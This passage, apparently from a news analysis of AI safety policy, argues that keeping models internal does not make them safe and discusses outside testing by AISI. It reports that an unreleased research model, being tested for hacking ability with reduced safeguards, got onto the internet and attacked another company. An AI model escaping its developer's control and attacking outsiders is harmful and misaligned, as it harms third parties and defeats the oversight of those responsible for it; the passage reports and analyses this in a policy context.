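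Anthropic rejected the idea that this would be enough. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," a spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. The Hugging Face break-in supports that reply. OpenAI's investigation attributed it mainly to a research model that the company had never released and was testing for hacking ability with reduced safeguards. The model got onto the internet and attacked another company. No decision about publishing weights or vetting customers could have prevented the attack.

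Secrecy would also remove the warning that a release or an outside test gives. After AISI tested the Astra models, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Outsiders can't prepare for an ability they haven't heard of, and another developer may reach it a few months later. A company could warn them without a release by letting AISI test an internal model and publish the results. The company would still have to control the model on its own computers, where its staff use it every day.
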